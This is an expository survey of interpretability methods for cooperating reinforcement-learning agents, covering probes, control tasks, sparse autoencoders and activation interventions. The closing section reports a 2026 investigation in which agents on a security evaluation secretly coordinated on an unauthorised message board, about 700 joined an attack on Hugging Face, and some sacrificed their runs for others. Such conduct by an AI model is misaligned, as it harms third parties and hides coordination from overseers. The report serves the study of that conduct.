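Testing both agents gives more information than a table. In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup trained a sender that knew the location of a goal on a 5-by-5 grid and a receiver that had to walk there from the centre. The sender sent one symbol at the start. After training, the researchers placed the goal on each free square in turn and recorded the sender's symbol. They also gave the receiver each symbol and mapped where it went. The symbols corresponded to regions of the grid. In one grid with few symbols available, a single symbol covered everything to the left of the centre.

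When the receiver starts in the centre, that symbol could equally well mean "the goal is on the left" or "go left". In an empty room, performance stopped improving at about eight messages, although the goal could be on any of 24 squares. Eight messages are enough to describe a set of shortest routes that covers the room, so the agents did not need a name for each place. Starting the receiver at the left edge would help distinguish the two meanings, because "go left" would then send it into a wall. But the receiver would have had little practice starting there, so it could also fail because the situation was unfamiliar.

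New objects can also distinguish between rival translations. In the four-object example, if every edible object in training is a circle, m could mean "edible" or "circle", and counting cannot show which. Researchers would need to introduce an edible square and see whether the sender uses m for it.

Once agents have learned names for all four objects, researchers can also test the listener by changing one part of a message. Suppose they intercept "pm", which refers to the red circle, and change p to q. The listener should choose the blue circle if m means "circle", or the blue square if m means "edible".

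## Reading concepts from an agent's internal activity

Researchers can intercept a message and see how the listener responds, but the pink agent that leaves greens for orange sends no messages. If pink tracks how likely orange is to interfere, the evidence is in its network's activations. Researchers most often look for such evidence with a linear probe.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a foraging agent's network carries the information that a neighbour gave food back last night. They first define this concept precisely enough for a program to label any moment in a game "yes" or "no". They then run the trained agent through many games with its weights fixed. At each moment, they save the label and the agent's activations h, such as the 512 numbers in its memory layer. Next, they fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

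p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 when the label is "yes" and close to 0 when it is "no". The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting changes only w and b, not the agent.

Finally, they test the probe on new games. Holding back random moments from the same games isn't enough, because the probe may already have been fitted to a neighbouring moment that is almost identical.

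### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used probes on agents that play in teams. They trained 30 agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The agents received only the pixels on their own screens and their game points, and couldn't send messages. After about 450,000 games, they won more often than strong human players.

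The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gave 200 facts, such as whether the agent is carrying the flag, whether its teammate was in view a short time ago and whether it is about to enter the other team's base. They fitted a probe for each fact using 4.5 million moments of play. The 200 facts represent far fewer than 200 separate concepts, because an agent that has the flag now usually had it a moment ago too.

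A probe's score is the chance that it gives a higher number to a randomly chosen moment when the fact is true than to one when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for "both flags are stray" (both lying away from their bases) scored 91% on the main agent and 70% on a weaker agent that had trained only against itself. The weaker agent also had a simpler memory, which may explain part of the gap. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the main agent, which is a better comparison because it has the same design.

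Information about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Information about the teammate's situation came later. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many units in the network, but by about 200,000 games it could be recovered from a single unit that was active when the teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this unit to "concept cells", neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person or thing.

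The researchers called a unit "distinctly selective" for a fact about the game if a simple threshold on the unit's activity classified more than 97% of moments correctly over 100 games. The main agent had four such units. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the fact is true. If a teammate held the flag only 3% of the time, always answering "no" would be right 97% of the time. The researchers also plotted how strongly each unit responded in each situation, which is better evidence than the accuracy alone.

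But a unit that tracks this fact perfectly may still not track the teammate. In a team of two, "my teammate has the flag" is true exactly when somebody is carrying the opponents' flag and the agent is not. The screen shows the flags' status, so the unit might depend on that display and on whether the agent is carrying anything. Researchers could test this in teams of three by checking whether the network's activity depends on which teammate has the flag.

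Jaderberg and colleagues write that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training". Nobody trained the agents on the 200 labels, but the designers supplied some of the distinctions. Each agent's reward was based on points that included a separate entry for a teammate picking up the flag, and the network received its latest reward as an input. The agents also had extra training in predicting rewards.

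It is also unclear what the agents used the information for. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate that was carrying the flag, but had mostly stopped by the end. The unit may have affected some other choice, such as when to defend the base. Jaderberg and colleagues define "knowledge" as information that a probe can recover, so by their definition an agent can know something that doesn't affect its behavior.

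### How a probe can mislead

A probe may succeed because the concept is easy to recover from the agent's input. Comparing the trained agent with an untrained copy helps detect this, as in the experiment on film reviews and a random network. Researchers can also fit a probe directly to the input.

A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar could not help with this control task, so a probe had to memorise each word's type.

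A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A nonlinear probe with a layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's slightly higher score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. When they reduced its layer to 10 units, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task.

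A control score depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective on a control task but selective by other tests, and questions the assumption that a network's activations contain nothing useful for a random task. When activations clearly identify each word, a probe can learn the word's random type more easily. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is why selectivity was lower in ELMo's first layer than in its second.

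In an invented example of these comparisons for the foraging agent, the real label is whether this neighbour gave food back last night, and it is "yes" half the time. The control task assigns each arrangement of agents and food a random "yes" or "no" that stays the same whenever that arrangement recurs.

| Invented accuracies | Real label | Random label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the current observation | 56% | 53% |
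| Linear probe on an untrained network's memory | 67% | 57% |
| Linear probe on the trained agent's memory | 91% | 62% |
| Large nonlinear probe on the trained agent's memory | 93% | 89% |

The current observation contains little about last night, and the untrained memory retains only traces of it. The linear probe does 24 points better on the trained agent than on the untrained one, and its selectivity is 29 points. So training has probably made something about last night easier to decode. The nonlinear probe gains two more points, but it does almost as well on random labels.

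The "something" may still be a different fact. Suppose that in 90% of the test cases, the neighbour gave food back if and only if the agent ate both foods last night. A probe that detected only the meal would score 90%. The 91% could therefore come from getting every case right when the two facts agree and only 10% right when they differ:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%

Researchers should report accuracy separately for the cases where the facts differ, such as nights when the greens came from someone else. If accuracy on those nights is 10%, the activations track the meal, and if it is about 90%, they probably track the neighbour's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a network "genuinely encodes the target property", but in this example selectivity is high whichever of the two the activations track.

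Time is another likely source of confusion. The foraging agents trade at night, so a probe for "I am about to receive food" might succeed just by detecting the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where states from early in a chain of reasoning were more likely to lead to success. It compares each probe with one fitted after shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported for the main layers beat their shuffled versions. Researchers could run the same check on the foraging agents by shuffling the labels among moments at the same step of the night.

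### AlphaZero during training

Researchers can find out when a concept becomes decodable by fitting the same kind of probe to copies of a network saved during training. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this with a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They probed for more than 100 human concepts, from having two bishops to the overall evaluation of a position by another chess program, Stockfish 8. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

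Many concepts became easier to decode after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave similar results. From 64,000 steps onwards, a linear probe on the middle layers could explain over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation. Some information about threats was easiest to decode in the early layers and much harder to decode in later ones, so probing only the last layer would have missed it.

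The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on its next move. McGrath and colleagues take this to mean that the network models its opponent's possible moves, which seems fair. But these moves follow from the board and the rules of chess and would be the same for any opponent, so the result isn't evidence that the network tracks a particular partner's habits, which the food-dropping agent would need to do. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it.

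The same method would suit Garbus and Pollack's foraging agents, which trained for a long time before they began to exchange food. If the concept "this neighbour gives food back" first became decodable from the agents' internal activity well after exchange was common, it could not explain how exchange started.

### "Black and white" or "mine and yours"

A probe can also fail because the researchers chose the wrong label. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, without reinforcement learning, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network never received a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

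Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

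Suppose one activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. On Black's turn, +1 means a black disc, and on White's turn it means a white one. A linear probe can't recover the colour from this activation, even if another activation indicates whose turn it is, because it can only add the two together. A nonlinear probe can use the turn to work out the colour. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes may therefore have been converting "mine and yours" into "black and white" themselves.

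The new labels also suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. AlphaZero's designers built this distinction into its input by always presenting the board from the perspective of the player to move, whereas the Othello network received only the moves.

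Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. In 1,000 positions, they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to make them represent one disc as having switched owner. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the added direction to 0.10 with it. The network's predictions therefore depend on these activations, which probing accuracy alone could not have shown.

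But this test does little to decide between the two sets of labels. Li and colleagues' more complicated changes, based on black and white, worked almost as well, with 0.12 errors. This makes sense because, on any given move, turning a black disc white also changes who owns it. The better evidence for "mine and yours" is that the same simple direction works on both players' turns. Some parts of the network also draw information only from every second move, which separates the two players' moves.

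Late in a game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could recover the whole board, so the board does not fully explain its predictions. But changing the board information still changed those predictions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses more than one method.

The two studies' baselines from untrained networks also differ. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right on 71% to 73% of squares, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would be right on about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data, so the lower figures look suspicious. Probes on the trained network do far better than either baseline, but using the lower one would exaggerate the improvement.

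The main result seems fairly robust across networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) train seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Similarly, a probe for "the blue agent has greens" might fail on a foraging agent whose network tracks "my partner has greens". In most of Garbus and Pollack's runs, each agent kept the same partner, so the two labels would apply at the same moments. Researchers would need to train agents with changing partners to tell which label fits better.

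### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output. One common method calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect an output such as the agent's choice of action. Jaderberg and colleagues made these maps for a unit that indicated whether an opponent had the flag. In one scene, the map first highlighted the opponent carrying the flag, then both opponents, and finally, after the agent's team had recovered the flag, the on-screen information.

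Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong, so they developed a way to test them by asking what would happen if the game were different. After applying it to three kinds of map in Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for exploring ideas than for explaining behaviour. A description such as "the agent watched the thief until the flag was safe and then checked the display" is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

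To test the flag unit, researchers could alter the display while leaving the opponents where they are. If the unit's activity changed, it would depend at least partly on the display. They could also move the flag to the other opponent without changing the display. The map can't replace these tests, because it shows the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and removing a flag or a player is a much larger change.

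### Features without preset labels

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for patterns in the activations without a list of concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this method is needed because networks store many pieces of information across the same units, so a single activation rarely has a meaning that people can name.

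The autoencoder is a separate small network. It turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers z, called features, and then uses z to build a copy x̂ of the original activations. Training makes the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises active features, so most are zero at any moment, and a larger λ leaves fewer active. A person then names a feature by looking at the situations in which it is most active.

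*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a single agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines where each shape belongs, and the agent's only feedback is whether each move is accepted. It usually tries one rule first and switches if its move is rejected. The agent learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning.

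For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the group of features that each indicated it correctly at least 80% of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, on average, and in all of those involving a given bucket. But the groups were also active in many other cases. When any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Finding the buckets is also not very surprising, since choosing one is part of the agent's action, and the researchers had trained the autoencoder to preserve information about actions.

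One feature was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as trying out one of the two rules. The feature could equally be called "opening move, circle to bucket 1", which requires no representation of a rule. Researchers could test these interpretations by checking whether the feature is also active when the agent opens with another shape that fits the same rule. The autoencoder had thousands of features, so some would match simple labels by chance, and repeating the analysis on an untrained agent would show how many.

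*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares a robot's features with events recorded separately from the autoencoder, which leaves the observer less freedom in naming the features. It also warns against assuming that every feature will have a single clear meaning, because a robot can succeed at a task without a general understanding of it.

People can sometimes test whether a concept is teachable without having a name for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts absent from human games, and kept those that could be taught to another AI system. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated them.

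These methods are less common in research on groups of agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability work in this field as "anecdotal". They recommend analysing agents after training instead of building simpler, understandable ones. For example, they suggest using probes to follow what each agent learns and sparse autoencoders to identify agents with similar roles. They report no experiments of their own and warn that interpretability methods can produce illusions.

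*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) feeds the transcripts of a group of language-model agents into a separate language model. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from that model and label what the agents wrote. Researchers can look for features that become more or less common during the agents' training. A feature named "offers to share" would help them find relevant passages among thousands of pages, but it would be a feature of the model reading the transcripts, so it would not show that the agents represent sharing.

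## Changing an agent's internal activity

An activation intervention, like the one on the Othello network, can show whether an agent uses the information that a probe finds.

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a foraging agent's activations that tracks whether it is night. Researchers shift the activations along that direction at noon, and the agent stops gathering food. This is weak evidence that the agent uses the concept of night, because almost any damage to the network could have the same effect. If the agent walks to the campfire and starts trading, as it normally does at night, damage is a much less likely explanation. Researchers therefore need to predict a specific change in behaviour, alter only the activations that carry the concept, and compare the result with the effect of random changes of equal size.

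The random comparison works because a random vector can disturb the network as much as the probe's weights do while changing the probe's score much less. Adding a linear probe's weight vector, w, to the activations raises the probe's score by ‖w‖², the squared length of w. Adding a random vector of the same length typically changes the score by only about 1/√n as much, where n is the number of activations. That is about 18% for 32 activations and 4% for 512.

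### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest demonstration is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. Its network has three memory layers and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call each pass a tick. Each layer has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for every square.

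Agents of this kind play better if they have to stand still for a few steps before starting. This may be a sign of planning, but something else could produce the same benefit. Bush and colleagues therefore probed for two concepts that a planner might use. The first is the direction in which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either is "never" if the agent won't do so again. The researchers could label a square only after seeing the rest of the game.

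Probes that read only a square's own 32 activations predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most of the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the arrows first marked a blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked.

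Those examples could be unusual, but Bush and colleagues also gave the agent 15 extra ticks of computation in 1,000 games by making it stand still for five steps. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. In another test, the obvious first push would block a corridor containing another box and target. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the network searches backward from the far end of the corridor.

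Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short option. The researchers changed the activations g for a square at position (x, y) by adding the probe's vector for the label they wanted:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

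The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This is a demanding test because they had marked only the start of that route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

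| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. Each level has only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may favour the long one. Their results varied widely between the five random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. The probe vectors still did much better in most cases, but the evidence is weaker for box routes in the first layer.

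In several examples, Bush and colleagues probed the network again four steps after the intervention began and found arrows along the long route, so the intervention had apparently changed the rest of the plan as well as the next move. They also examined copies of the agent saved early in training. Standing still began to help reliably only once the probes could recover the two concepts well.

This is strong evidence that the agent uses information about its future moves, although nobody gave it labels for those moves during training. But the agent acted alone, and boxes, unlike partners, don't have habits that an agent needs to learn. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, again with agents that had no partners.

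### Testing "my partner will return the food"

Researchers could apply the same design to Garbus and Pollack's foraging agents, but they would have to change the training and add some comparisons:

1. Train the agents on reward alone, with some partners that return food and some that don't. The partners' colour, position and supplies should vary independently of whether they return food. In most of the original runs, each agent had one regular partner, so "my partner will return the food" would rarely have been false.
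2. Label each moment by what the partner would do if the agent dropped food. Researchers could copy the state of the game, make the agent drop food in the copy, and record whether the partner gives any back within ten steps.
3. Fit a probe to the 512 activations in the agent's memory layer, with the usual controls. This would be harder than in Sokoban, because the memory layer has no map showing which activations concern which partner.
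4. Write down the predictions. Raising the probe's score near a partner that never returns food should make the agent drop some and then go to where the partner's food would normally appear. Lowering the score near a reliable partner should stop the drops. Neither change should affect how the agent gathers food by day.
5. Compare the effects with those of random vectors of equal length, and with vectors for related concepts such as "it is night".
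6. Repeat the test on several separately trained groups, since the original runs produced different arrangements.

Even a successful probe might have found something simpler. If the agent usually drops food when it is likely to get some back, the probe could be detecting the network's preparation for the drop. The possible meanings lead to different predictions:

| What the activations indicate | If researchers raise them while the agent has food | If the agent has no food |
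|---|---|---|
| "This partner will return the food" | It drops food near this partner, then goes for the partner's food | It may gather food to trade or stay near this partner |
| "A partner is near" | It treats reliable and unreliable partners alike | It may move as if another agent were beside it |
| "Drop food now" | It drops food even when alone | Nothing changes |

### Policies built around named concepts

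Another approach is to build the concepts into the network, so that researchers know where to find them. Grupen did this in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, using what he calls concept bottleneck policies. One part of the network turns the agent's observation into estimates of concepts that people have named, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup. The other part chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

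L = L_RL + λL_C

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_C measures errors in the concept estimates, and λ sets how much those errors count. With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents earned about as much reward as agents without the bottleneck.

Grupen trained pairs of agents to cook and deliver tomato soup, then overwrote all of each agent's estimates about its teammate. In a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, reward collapsed for pairs that had divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other handling dishes, but hardly changed for pairs whose agents had learned to cook separately. In a kitchen with a barrier, where the agents had to pass items across, reward fell almost to zero for every policy. This is a useful check because neither agent can make soup alone there.

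When Grupen overwrote one teammate concept at a time, only changing the direction the teammate was facing lowered reward. He repeated the test with directions the teammate often faced and with unusual ones, and reward fell in both cases, so the fall is less likely to have come from an unfamiliar input. But a common direction can still be unusual for a particular position, such as when a teammate at the tomato counter appears to face away from it.

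The agents' reliance on a teammate's direction also depended on the list of concepts. When Grupen trained new agents without the direction concept, they relied mainly on whether the teammate had soup. The reliance on direction therefore does not show that cooperation in this kitchen requires attention to where a teammate is facing.

Grupen looked for "lazy" agents by overwriting what each agent estimated about itself. The team's reward fell sharply if the agent had been contributing and didn't change if it had stood still throughout the game. In one pair, disrupting the unproductive agent still reduced the reward slightly. Grupen interprets a smaller drop as a sign of a lazier agent, but the disrupted agent may have got in its teammate's way.

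The most socially complicated case was Cleanup, the apple-picking game with a river to clean. Interventions made the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rise and fall together, which suggested that they were coordinating. To check, Grupen tried to predict the outcome of each intervention from the outcomes of all the others, with a penalty that removed weak links. He found no link between the two agents' concepts about each other, but he found a strong link between Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of where Agent 4 was facing.

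Agent 4 cleaned the river, and apples then grew in the area it had left. Agent 1 used its estimates of pollution and of Agent 4's direction to decide when to go there and eat. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2, which explains why their rewards had seemed connected. Grupen describes Agent 1 as exploiting Agent 4's public service, but none of the concepts in the network represents service or exploitation. The interventions support the narrower claim that Agent 1's foraging depends on the two estimates.

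Most of these tests measured only whether reward fell. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a more specific test, in a game of tag between teams of two. Forcing a concept called "Range" to 1 made agents much more likely to try to tag, while forcing teammates to have the same "Target" made the team win less often. The change in tagging is better evidence of what "Range" does in the network than a lower win rate would be.

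All of these experiments show that agents rely on the concepts. They don't show that reward alone would have produced the concepts, because the designers built them in. Grupen lists the need to specify concepts by hand as a limitation and suggests learning them automatically.

### Concepts learned without labels

Two later systems try to do this. In both, "concepts" refers to numbers that begin with no meaning. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses 16 concepts to help combine the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. The researchers interpret the concepts by comparing the activity of one randomly chosen concept with features such as an agent's health, and by plotting several concepts to see whether they form clusters. The plots show some structure, but they don't give the concepts names that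 anyone could check.

Ge and colleagues say that their system supports interventions during testing, but they report no results from such interventions. In their example, the network gives a concept a probability of 0.1, and a human expert who knows that the concept is present changes this to 1. It is hard to see how an expert could know that an unnamed concept is present.

Another problem is that each agent chooses its action from its own estimates of future reward, and the system uses the concepts only afterwards, when it combines those estimates. The design also requires the best action for the team to match the best action for each agent separately. Changing a concept after training should therefore change the estimate of the team's reward without changing what any agent does.

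Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, put the concepts inside the agents. Each agent has 16 slots, and its estimates of future reward depend on what they contain. A slot has one set of numbers for when its concept is present and another for when it is absent, and the network mixes the two:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The agents get no concept labels, but part of their training is to reconstruct their observations from the slots.

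Sun and colleagues name the slots once training is finished. They calculate how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the features of one enemy, and then match each part to a different slot. Eleven slots get names this way, including "enemy unit 3 tracking" and "teammate 1 monitoring". The procedure assigns a slot to every part, even if the best match is poor. The observation also lists enemies and teammates separately, so the designers had already supplied some of the distinctions.

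Unlike Ge and colleagues, they ran interventions. In a StarCraft battle between three agent-controlled units and five enemies, they forced one slot's probability to 0 or 1 and played ten games with each setting. The unaltered agents won all their games.

| Name given to the slot | Win rate with the concept forced absent | Win rate with the concept forced present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit 3 tracking | 0% | 30% |
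| Self-state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy unit 1 tracking | 10% | 20% |
| Teammate 1 monitoring | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 monitoring | 90% | 90% |

Some of these effects are far too large to be chance, so the agents depend on some of the slots. But there was no comparison with random changes, and losing a battle after a slot is changed doesn't show that the slot was named correctly. If a slot tracks enemy 3, forcing it to "absent" should make the agents ignore that enemy but keep fighting the others. Sun and colleagues followed the slot named for enemy 1 through one game, and its activity dropped sharply when that enemy died. This supports the name, though other changes in the battle at that moment could also have caused the drop.

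Changing the teammate slots is the closest these experiments come to changing a social concept in agents trained without concept labels, and it had very little effect. A 90% win rate means one loss in ten games, and agents that normally win 95% of the time would lose at least one of ten games about 40% of the time anyway. The paper instead bases its account of cooperation on scores for how much weight one agent gives to another. In its main example, Agent 1's score for Agent 3 rises from about an even split between two teammates to 0.541, but nobody altered the score to see whether behaviour changed.

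Even a large effect would not have answered the food-dropping question, because "teammate 1 monitoring" refers to what an agent observes about a teammate, such as its condition. None of these studies altered an agent's expectation of what a partner would do next when the agent had formed that expectation without labels.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal play. When Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their changes to the Sokoban agent, weak changes had little effect. Very strong ones also failed, probably because the activations were too unlike any the network had produced in training. Altering more squares on the long route made the intervention work better when the changes were weak and worse when they were strong. Researchers who tried only very strong changes might have concluded that the agent didn't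 use the plan. In a study of the foraging agents, researchers could keep each change within the range of activations recorded during ordinary trading.

Changes can also have side effects, because networks often store several kinds of information in the same activations. Suppose the vector for "my partner will return the food" is at 60 degrees to the vector for "it is night". Adding the food vector also moves the activations along the night vector by half as much, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The agent might then drop food because it usually trades at night. Comparing the result with the effect of a random vector probably wouldn't reveal this, because a random vector would rarely overlap so much with the night vector. Researchers could remove the overlapping part of the food vector and repeat the test.

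A backup route can hide a real dependence. Suppose an agent drops food if either of two parts of its network indicates that the partner is reliable:

| State of the two parts | Does the agent drop food? |
|---|---|
| Both active | Yes |
| Researchers switch off the first | Yes |
| Researchers switch off the second | Yes |
| Researchers switch off both | No |
| Both inactive at the start, and researchers switch on either one | Yes |

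Researchers should test changes in both directions, because switching one part on when the agent is near an unreliable partner would reveal an effect that switching it off does not.

Something similar may explain the weak effect of the teammate slots in *Escaping Local Views*. Each agent also receives a summary built from all the agents' concepts. Forcing an agent's "teammate 1 monitoring" slot to "absent" might therefore leave information about that teammate available through the summary, which draws on the teammate's own slots. Blocking both routes at once could test this.

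Backup routes are easier to block in concept bottleneck policies, because researchers can overwrite all the estimates about a teammate at once. But information about the teammate can still leak through the other estimates. For example, a network could encode it in tiny errors in its estimate of a tomato's position. Grupen tested for leaks in Cleanup by replacing every estimate with the true value, which would erase anything hidden in the errors. The agents' reward fell only slightly, so they were probably not relying much on hidden information.

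## Language-model agents that describe their own cooperation

The foraging agents had no word for sharing, so the word always came from an observer. A language model learns to continue text written by people, which includes many sentences about sharing, teamwork and sacrifice. When developers then train the model by reinforcement learning to act as an agent, it can describe its own cooperation in those words.

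A language model almost certainly has some representation of what people mean by "sharing", since it can use the word correctly in new sentences. It is unclear whether that representation plays any part in why the agent hands something over. The agent's own description is weak evidence that it does, because people often describe handing things over as sharing, and the model may use the word only because it fits the text so far.

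### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills, and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

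The investigators sorted the messages by patterns in their text. About 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 contained questions or requests. Nearly 25,000 were addressed to particular agents.

These counts show plenty of signalling, but individual cases are better evidence of positive listening (changing behaviour because of a message). In one case, an agent suggested emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed it. The first wrote that the veto was clear, and it seems to have dropped the plan.

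Agents also copied each other's conventions. On 9 July, one agent created an inbox for messages from others, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, because the board had become crowded. Eight hours after that, an agent inspected a recently created inbox, wrote that it would use the new convention, and made its own inbox, which eventually collected 124 entries. This happened during an evaluation, not training, so the convention spread through what agents read, whereas the codes in Skyrms's urn model formed through repeated reward.

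### Three vocabularies for the same acts

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test, and only other agents could use the results. The table compares the agents' and investigators' descriptions of such acts with the language in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

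| What happened | Agents' words | Investigators' words | Journalists' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent risked its own task to get information for others | "sacrifice", "permadeath" | "self-risking experiments" | "sacrificed their own" (Axios) |
| Agents exchanged information and divided up work | "collective", "swarm" | "collaboration" | "built an organization" (Axios), "colluding" (Fortune) |
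| One agent gave tasks to many others | "coordinator" | "key coordinator and assigner of tasks" | "new boss" (Axios) |

The agents describe an individual giving something up, whereas Axios describes the group giving up one of its members. The investigators' term refers only to the risk and does not specify a motive, although they also write that some agents' reasoning reflected "peer altruism".

"Sacrifice" implies that the agent lost something it valued. Many of the agents that volunteered had little computing budget left, or had concluded that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent had a very large budget left and at first objected that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. After others urged it to go ahead, it wrote that its own "utility" might already be near zero, which made the sacrifice "rational". By that estimate it was giving up very little, but it was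 mistaken about the scorer and may have had a much better chance than it thought.

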